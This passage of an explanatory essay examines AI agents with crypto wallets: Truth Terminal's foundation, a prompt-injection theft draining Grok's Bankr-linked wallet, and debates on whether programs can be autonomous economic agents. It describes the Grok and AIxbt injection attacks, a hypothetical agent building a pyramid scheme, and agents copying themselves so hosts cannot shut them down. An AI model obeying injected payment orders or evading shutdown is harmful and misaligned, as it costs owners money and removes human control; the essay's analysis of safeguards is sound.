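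Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, put the sale at 25 million dollars. That is close to the value of 15 million tokens at the market price before the news, so it is probably not what the buyer paid. Two days after the sale, the tokens were worth just under 22 million dollars. Buyers of large blocks usually want a discount, and this one had also accepted limits on reselling, so the sale may have brought in much less than either figure.

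Although the sale was private, Fartcoin fell 13 per cent in a day once the news was out, and some holders complained that a human operator had cashed out a supposedly autonomous bot. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) reported that GOAT rose 16 per cent because Ayrey had used proceeds from the sale to buy more of it. The bot then held about 0.5 per cent of all GOAT, worth roughly 1.6 million dollars.

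People made the decisions about Truth Terminal's wallet. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* describes how Ayrey and a "financial committee" discussed the wallet in early January and accepted the buyer's offer. According to Pirate Wires, the bot has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, but those offers have not transferred it to him.

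### A foundation in place of an owner

In early 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation to hold Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property, and assembled a council to act as the bot's agents and advocates. CoinGape reports that he compared the arrangement to a guardianship or conservatorship, in which someone manages the affairs of a person who cannot, and called it a short-term solution. The long-term aim is to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Until then, human custodians sign contracts for it.

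Tax made it urgent to settle who owned the tokens. Vasileva reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign them to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. Nobody expected the bot to be the taxpayer. Ayrey could have owed tax on tokens he had not asked for and could not have sold at the price used to tax them. Strangers can send tokens to a wallet without anyone's consent, but a person may still be responsible for them.

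The foundation protects the bot better than when everything depended on Ayrey, because its custodians can have duties that a court would enforce and the tokens need not pass to his heirs or creditors. The people who run the foundation, not the bot, have the power to make payments, and a bank could identify them like the directors of any other organisation.

The remaining tokens have probably lost most of their value. *What Is Fartcoin?* (Rabbit, 2026), a guide on a trading site, puts Fartcoin 92 per cent below its peak of 2.48 dollars, or at about 20 cents. If the foundation has kept the 5.1 million Fartcoin left after the sale, they would be worth about 1 million dollars at that price, down from 7.4 million in January 2025.

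### A wallet that nobody at xAI opened

Ayrey knew that he was running a wallet, but Grok's wallet was created automatically. Bankr, a service that lets people trade tokens by writing messages to its bot on X, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Grok's account got one because Grok answers users on X who mention it. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that no one at xAI administered the wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

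Grok's wallet strongly supports the premise that a program can hold value without anyone being identified. Nobody filled in a form or even asked for the wallet. But the account it belonged to was hardly anonymous, since xAI is well known to run Grok.

The wallet's DRB tokens date from March 2025, when an X user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr issued the token under that name. Grok's account counted as the token's creator, so its wallet received a share of the fees on DRB trades.

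This is closer to earning money than anything Truth Terminal did, because the fees resulted from something Grok had written. But Grok was answering a user's question, as it routinely does. A person had the idea of launching a token, and Bankr's software created one from Grok's answer.

### The payment of 4 May 2026

On 4 May 2026 an outsider posted a public message designed to make Grok write a payment instruction. Bankr's system treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the outsider 3 billion DRB, worth about 174,000 dollars at the time. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident database, gives a range of 150,000 to 200,000 dollars.

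The recipient quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. BeInCrypto puts the loss at roughly $150,000 in one place and the tokens' value at $174,000 in another. The difference may come from rounding or from prices taken at different times. Selling 3 billion units of a small memecoin at once would also have brought in less than their value at the quoted price.

The payment was a theft, and nobody at xAI or Bankr approved it. In that sense it was the most autonomous transaction in the history of either Truth Terminal or Grok. Grok's text triggered the transfer, but the outsider had determined who would be paid.

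### Who could have refused

Bankr says that it does not have custody of the wallet or hold its keys, yet it signed the transfer and sent it to the blockchain. Both can be true if the key is stored with another company or in an enclave and Bankr has the right to request signatures, as with several of the wallets that firms run for agents. But a thief, a court or an owner who wants the money cares about who can obtain a signature. Bankr could, so the wallet resembles a hosted one.

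An earlier version of Bankr's software ignored replies from Grok, so that nobody could pass instructions to one AI model through another. The company dropped this safeguard by mistake, or at least without replacing it, when it rewrote the software. It has since added a stricter block. Customers can now also restrict which internet addresses may give orders, limit what each access key can do, and switch off actions triggered by replies on X.

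Bankr can also block payments through its service for all customers at once. It suspended transactions after attackers drained 14 wallets on the service.

xAI could have intervened too, though it may never have thought about it. Bankr said that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. On that account, an xAI employee with access to the account could have moved the tokens somewhere safe, and the company could have told Grok not to answer Bankr. The wallet had no administrator because nobody had taken on the job.

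### How most of the money came back

Bankr said it got back about 80 per cent of the funds. At the price on the day of the transfer, that is about 139,000 dollars, with about 35,000 still in dispute. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected Bankr's account and called the case outright theft. It said the person who took the funds offered to return 80 per cent only after the community had obtained his personal details.

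If the group is right, the recovery depended on identifying the person who took the tokens, which gave him a reason to bargain. He had been able to take them on the blockchain without giving a name, and he deleted his X profile within minutes of the transfer. An issuer could have frozen his proceeds immediately, as Tether did after the Binance theft, only if he had swapped them for a stablecoin.

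The dispute over the remaining 20 per cent was between people. Grok could not bring a claim, and xAI had never treated the tokens as its own. The money went back to Bankr, which says it is not the wallet's custodian. A judge would have trouble identifying the victim, because xAI's account was the registered creator, Bankr ran the system that made the transfer, and the DRB holders were harmed when the taker sold.

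### The two wallets compared

| | Truth Terminal | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the assets | Andreessen's grant and tokens that strangers sent | Fees from people trading DRB |
| Who could get a payment signed | Ayrey, and later a foundation run by people | Bankr's software, on orders from Grok's X account |
| Who could refuse | Ayrey, and later the foundation | Bankr, and xAI through its control of the account |
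| Paper value | About 43 million dollars in January 2025 | About 174,000 dollars for the DRB lost |
| Value when sold | Undisclosed, for Fartcoin worth about 22 to 25 million at market prices | Roughly 150,000 dollars at most estimates' lower end |
| Outcome | People manage the wallets on the bot's behalf | About 80 per cent went back to Bankr |

A supporter of autonomous agents could reply that both wallets were badly built. Truth Terminal's operator kept the key because he had no safer option in 2024, and an enclave like TEE_HEE's could have held it instead. That would have changed the answer to Armstrong's question, but it would also have given control of 43 million dollars in tokens to a chatbot that had once promoted a coin because someone threatened it with a microwave.

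Grok's wallet shows the risk of letting software make payments without a person's approval. A language model receives both instructions and information as text, so anyone who can write to it can try to direct its spending. Ayrey's review protected Truth Terminal's money from this, but it also meant that he, rather than the software, decided how the money was used.

Spending limits are a compromise between the two. A smart contract that let Grok's wallet send at most 100 dollars a day would have reduced the loss to 100 dollars without anyone having to approve each payment. But somebody would have had to choose that limit, and nobody had taken responsibility for the wallet until the tokens were gone.

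## Whether a program with a wallet is an economic agent

The payment from Grok's wallet needed no human approval, but an outsider had chosen the payee, so the absence of approval can't be the whole test of premise 5. Software-only economic agency also requires that the program obtain, hold and spend value by its own decisions and keep going without people, which gives four tests:

- **Obtaining:** strangers pay the program for something, and the income covers its costs. Gifts and the developer's deposits don't count.
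- **Holding:** nobody else can sign for the money.
- **Spending:** the program picks the payee, the amount and the moment, and no one has to consent.
- **Maintenance:** the program keeps running, with its bills paid and its software in repair, after everyone who launched it has walked away.

As Xu concedes, "its own decisions" can't mean that the program chose its own purpose. Qu and colleagues, who study self-supporting agents, also assume that a developer set the main goal in advance. A hired manager also pursues goals that the owners set, so the tests concern only how the program pursues its goal.

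### Automation, delegation and ownership

In automation, a program carries out payments that a person has already decided on. A standing order that sends 1,500 dollars to a landlord on the first of every month needs no approval each time, but the tenant chose the payee, the amount and the date. The tenant would still have made those choices if a smart contract sent the payments.

In delegation, a program makes choices within limits that a person can change. A shop owner might give an agent a card with 500 dollars a month for packaging and let it choose among suppliers. The owner can cancel the card at any time. Coinbase for Agents works this way, and so does a smart-contract wallet whose owner has registered a second key for a program.

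The legal owner of an asset may make no decisions about it. A baby can inherit a house, for example, and a trading program can make every decision about a fund that belongs entirely to savers. The law recognises only people and legal entities as owners, so no program owns its tokens, but a program may still decide what happens to them.

### The case for agency

Xu first argues that participation is open, because a program with a pair of keys can trade without a sponsor. Xu writes that an agent still dependent on human intermediaries remains a tool, not a participant in the economy.

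Blockchains also let strangers settle a deal without trusting each other. People rely on courts to enforce deals, but a court can't usefully fine or jail a program. Xu proposes using a smart contract instead. Suppose a program wants the prime factors of a large number and deposits 5 USDC in a contract. Another program submits the factors, and the contract multiplies them and releases the money if the product matches. If no correct answer arrives by Friday, the contract returns the deposit.

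This works because the contract can check the answer itself. It couldn't check a translation, a logo or the delivery of a parcel. Xu lists this problem as unsolved because the services that feed outside facts to contracts depend on human operators or trusted third parties. For most work that people pay for, the two programs would still have to trust a third party to judge the result.

Xu's remaining argument is about very small payments. Agents might pay 0.001 dollars for one use of a model, or 0.00001 for a database record, far too often for a person to approve each payment. Making each payment separately on a blockchain would be too expensive, since the quarter of a cent in gas that Ling and colleagues estimated for Base is 2.5 times the price of the model use and 250 times the price of the record. Xu proposes that two programs keep a signed running tally and settle only the total on the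 blockchain, so 10,000 records would cost 10 cents plus a small fee.

AI firms already charge customers tiny fractions of a cent per word, tally the charges and send a monthly bill. Small blockchain payments therefore matter most to a program that can't get an account.

### The case that a wallet gives no autonomy

Allen and colleagues trace the belief in autonomous wallets to two meanings of the word "autonomous". AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of strictly following fixed rules. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a contract autonomous if nobody can tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which the survey calls execution autonomy.

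Being able to plan and being hard to shut down are separate kinds of autonomy, and a program can have one without the other. Tornado Cash's main contracts keep running even if a government objects, but they only follow a few fixed rules. A chatbot may be able to plan a week's work, but it stops when its operator turns off the server. Giving the chatbot a private key doesn't improve its planning or prevent its operator from shutting it down.

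Company cards support the survey's further point that automatic payments don't need a blockchain. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the American fintech firm Mercury launched cards in August 2026 that give an agent its own payment credential, so it doesn't have to use a person's. By November, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), Ramp, Corpay and Sunrate were also offering agents cards for paying vendors, booking travel and buying supplies.

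Xu's best reply is that every such card depends on a company and stops working if that company closes, while a private key keeps working for whoever has it. Allen and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a blockchain can treat a program's payment like anyone else's and resist attempts to suppress it, which matters to users who expect censorship.

Their best answer is that the money can survive without keeping the program running, and a balance is no use to a program that nobody runs. They don't rule out independent programs, and they cite experiments in which AI models made working copies of themselves on the same machine.

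The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Xu lists what a program would need to operate without people, including a key. Allen and colleagues point out that programs lack most of the other items.

### Earnings that buy computing

Qu and colleagues say what the other items are. Their "self-sovereign agent" works without supervision, gets and spends enough to keep itself going, can move or copy itself so that no one party can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change. It pays its own way when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its costs:

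E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

An agent that spends 20 dollars a day on running its model, 3 on outside tools, 5 on servers and storage, 50 cents on transaction fees and 1.50 on failed attempts has to earn 30 dollars a day to cover its costs.

A program that can't borrow needs enough money on hand to pay its costs as they come due, even if its revenue covers them on average. For example, a program that spends 30 dollars a day and earns 900 dollars at the end of every 30 days breaks even, but if it starts with only 300 dollars, it runs out of money and stops after ten days.

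The agent must also be able to turn its earnings into computing reliably. Qu and colleagues note that some suppliers of models and servers accept cryptocurrency. But an agent on a single server still depends on its host, which can disable it by shutting the machine down, whatever its balance. Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent would need to copy itself, and that its copies would persist if new ones started faster than hosts removed old ones.

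Each copy of the program needs an income, and a line of copies can die out even if copies tend to start faster than they disappear. Suppose a copy survives for ten days on average and starts another every five days on average, both at random. The number of copies then tends to grow, but a line that begins with a single copy still dies out half the time, because the early copies may all disappear before they multiply.

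There is little evidence that agents can earn this much for long. Qu and colleagues cite a social media post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. That is about 29 dollars a day, close to Sami's budget, but the money came through a platform, and platforms normally pay accounts that somebody has registered. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that most benchmarks of paid work test isolated tasks, while an agent supporting itself would have to keep finding work. They also acknowledge that websites ban accounts they recognise as automated.

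### The operator dies

Suppose a developer, Ruth, has built a program that summarises news for other people's agents. It runs in an enclave on a rented server, and the only key to its wallet is inside that enclave. The wallet holds 12,000 USDC and some ether for gas. The program earns 10 dollars a day and costs 30 dollars a day to run, of which 25 goes to suppliers that take USDC and 5 to the hosting company, which bills Ruth's credit card every month. Ruth then dies, and nobody else knows about the program.

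A day after its owner dies, the program still answers requests, collects small payments and pays for its model. Her name was never on the blockchain, so her death changes nothing there. Legally, the tokens most likely belong to her estate, but the executor hasn't heard of them and can't sign for them. A human agent's authority generally ends when the person who gave it dies, so if the program were an employee, it would no longer be authorized to spend the money. The program would count as an economic agent if that only meant paying without human approval.

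After a month, the balance is 11,550 USDC. Ruth's bank has learned of her death and blocked the card, so the monthly hosting bill of 150 dollars is unpaid. The hosting company sends reminders and, after a grace period, suspends the server. The wallet holds enough to pay the bill for more than six years, but the company doesn't take tokens. The key is lost when the enclave shuts down, so the executor can't move the money.

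If the host does take USDC, the program can pay it directly. The wallet then loses 20 dollars a day and still holds 4,700 USDC after a year, enough for nearly eight more months. By then, other things have probably gone wrong. The domain name, which Ruth used to renew by card, has expired, and a registrar needs somebody's contact details for a new one. The supplier may have withdrawn the model that the program calls. Researchers may have found a flaw in the processor, leading cautious customers to reject its certificates.

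Current AI models could write most of the software repairs, but Ruth's design determines whether the enclave would run them. If she made the code unchangeable, customers can verify what the program does, but the program can't adapt. If she let the program rewrite itself, it may adapt, but customers can learn little from the original code's certificate about what it will do next.

Ruth's program would pass all four tests if it earned 30 dollars a day and handled the repairs and the domain name. This is possible in principle, but nobody has shown a program doing it. Even then, a court that located the server could have it switched off, which would destroy the estate's money along with the program. A court could also order Circle to block the address, and the program would stop when its bills came due. The executor might do best to message the program and ask for the tokens back, and the answer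 would depend on Ruth's instructions to it.

### Harm from partial agency

Most of the dangers exist even if a program can't outlive its owner. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) trace them to properties of crypto that become more dangerous when combined with agents, which make mistakes, may pursue the wrong goal and can run in large numbers.

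| Property of crypto | Name for the harm | How the harm arises |
|---|---|---|
| No bank or government stands between payer and payee | Autonomy | People may be unable to stop an agent's payments |
| Nobody can reverse a payment or alter most contracts | Autonomy | Mistakes and thefts stand, and a fraudulent contract keeps taking money after its maker is gone |
| Addresses carry no names | Anonymity | Investigators may not learn which agent did the harm, or that an agent did it |
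| Contracts pay out automatically | Automaticity | An agent can offer a reward for a crime, and strangers can rely on collecting it |

Their main example is an operator who tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The operator didn't ask for fraud and could still switch the agent off, so this is delegation with very loose limits. But switching off the agent wouldn't remove the contract, which could go on attracting victims.

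Agents with owners have also caused real losses. According to Marino and Juels, an agent called Lobstar Wilde was supposed to tip someone 100 dollars in SOL, Solana's own token, but sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send about 100,000 dollars in ether. A bank can often reverse such payments.

Marino and Juels overstate how hard crypto is to control when they write that none of the banks' controls are viable on a blockchain. Circle, for example, can freeze USDC, which makes up nearly all the money in x402 payments. Their claim fits ether and unalterable contracts much better. Elsewhere, they accept that freezes, and checks where crypto is exchanged for ordinary money, make the harms milder. They reply to critics who see only familiar crypto crimes with a new culprit that agents act at a larger scale than people and are more prone to error.

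Proposed safeguards include testing every agent before release for its ability to learn to use crypto unprompted, and testing agents before they get wallets, including for a tendency to create scams or hide transactions. Agents with access could have spending limits, a second signature from a person or a more trusted agent, payments that someone can reverse, and contracts with an off switch. Exchanges and wallet firms would monitor agents' known addresses, and platforms that can freeze funds could ask for proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint, when a payment looks unusual.

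Spending limits and second signatures would have prevented most of the damage in cases like Lobstar Wilde's. They do little when a developer leaves them out, and monitoring is hard when a program's payment looks the same on the blockchain as a person's. Regulators may also treat an off switch as a sign of control, so a developer who adds one for safety could become a regulated business.

Someone must also pay for any harm an agent causes. Xu recommends holding the agent's human sponsor liable at first, then gradually shifting to insurance and deposits from the agents themselves. Qu and colleagues would let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds but keep the people who deploy or profit from it liable, so that they could not use the agent to avoid liability. Xu's plan needs an identified person at the start, which identity checks provide.

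### Permission to spend

Businesses mostly want to delegate spending to software. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents may need only permission to spend a company's money, not money of their own. The company's treasury would keep the cash in one place and authorize software to make approved purchases. Cards, stablecoins and bank transfers would be interchangeable, and the system that sets who may pay whom, how much and for what would matter most. A company that thinks this way would see an agent holding money the company cannot take back as a fault in its controls.

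Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has proposed something similar for financial firms. On 3 July 2026 it published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which it developed with eight companies, including Circle, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. It justified the framework by saying that agents increasingly act too fast for practical human oversight, according to Bernama's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance*.

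PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) describes a system for controlling what an AI agent may do. One component records what the agent is and what it may do, and another stores the rules that apply to it. An engine checks each proposed action against those rules, and a log records every decision. Suppose a firm lets an agent pay suppliers up to 500 dollars and wants a person to approve anything between 500 and 5,000. The engine would allow a payment of 80 dollars, hold one of 800 for approval, and refuse one of 8,000. It can also let a payment through and flag it for review.

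The framework isn't binding, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it doesn't indicate what future rules will require. The central bank told parliament in August that its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it is still finalising, cover agents. A bank that followed the framework would have to stop Ruth's program at the first step, because the person who authorised it is dead. A program paying from its own wallet would face no such check unless the payee's firm imposed one.

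American lawmakers have so far only asked questions about payments started by software. *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that members of the House Financial Services Committee pressed Circle on the identity controls such payments would need at a hearing on 2 September 2026. Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, a former chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, appeared before the committee (*Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, Tarbert, 2026). *Circle president Heath Tarbert tells House lawmakers* (Shopifreaks, 2026) summarises his argument that agents work around the clock for people and companies and need payment systems that do the same. Bryan Steil, a member of the committee, asked whether the smart contracts governing such payments need more work.

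Tarbert also argued that without American rules for stablecoins, agents would turn to offshore dollar tokens with weaker backing, or to another currency. He has an interest in this argument because Circle issues the main American alternative. But Huione's unfreezable coin shows that some users move to issuers outside the reach of American courts. An agent instructed to avoid interruptions could make the same choice.
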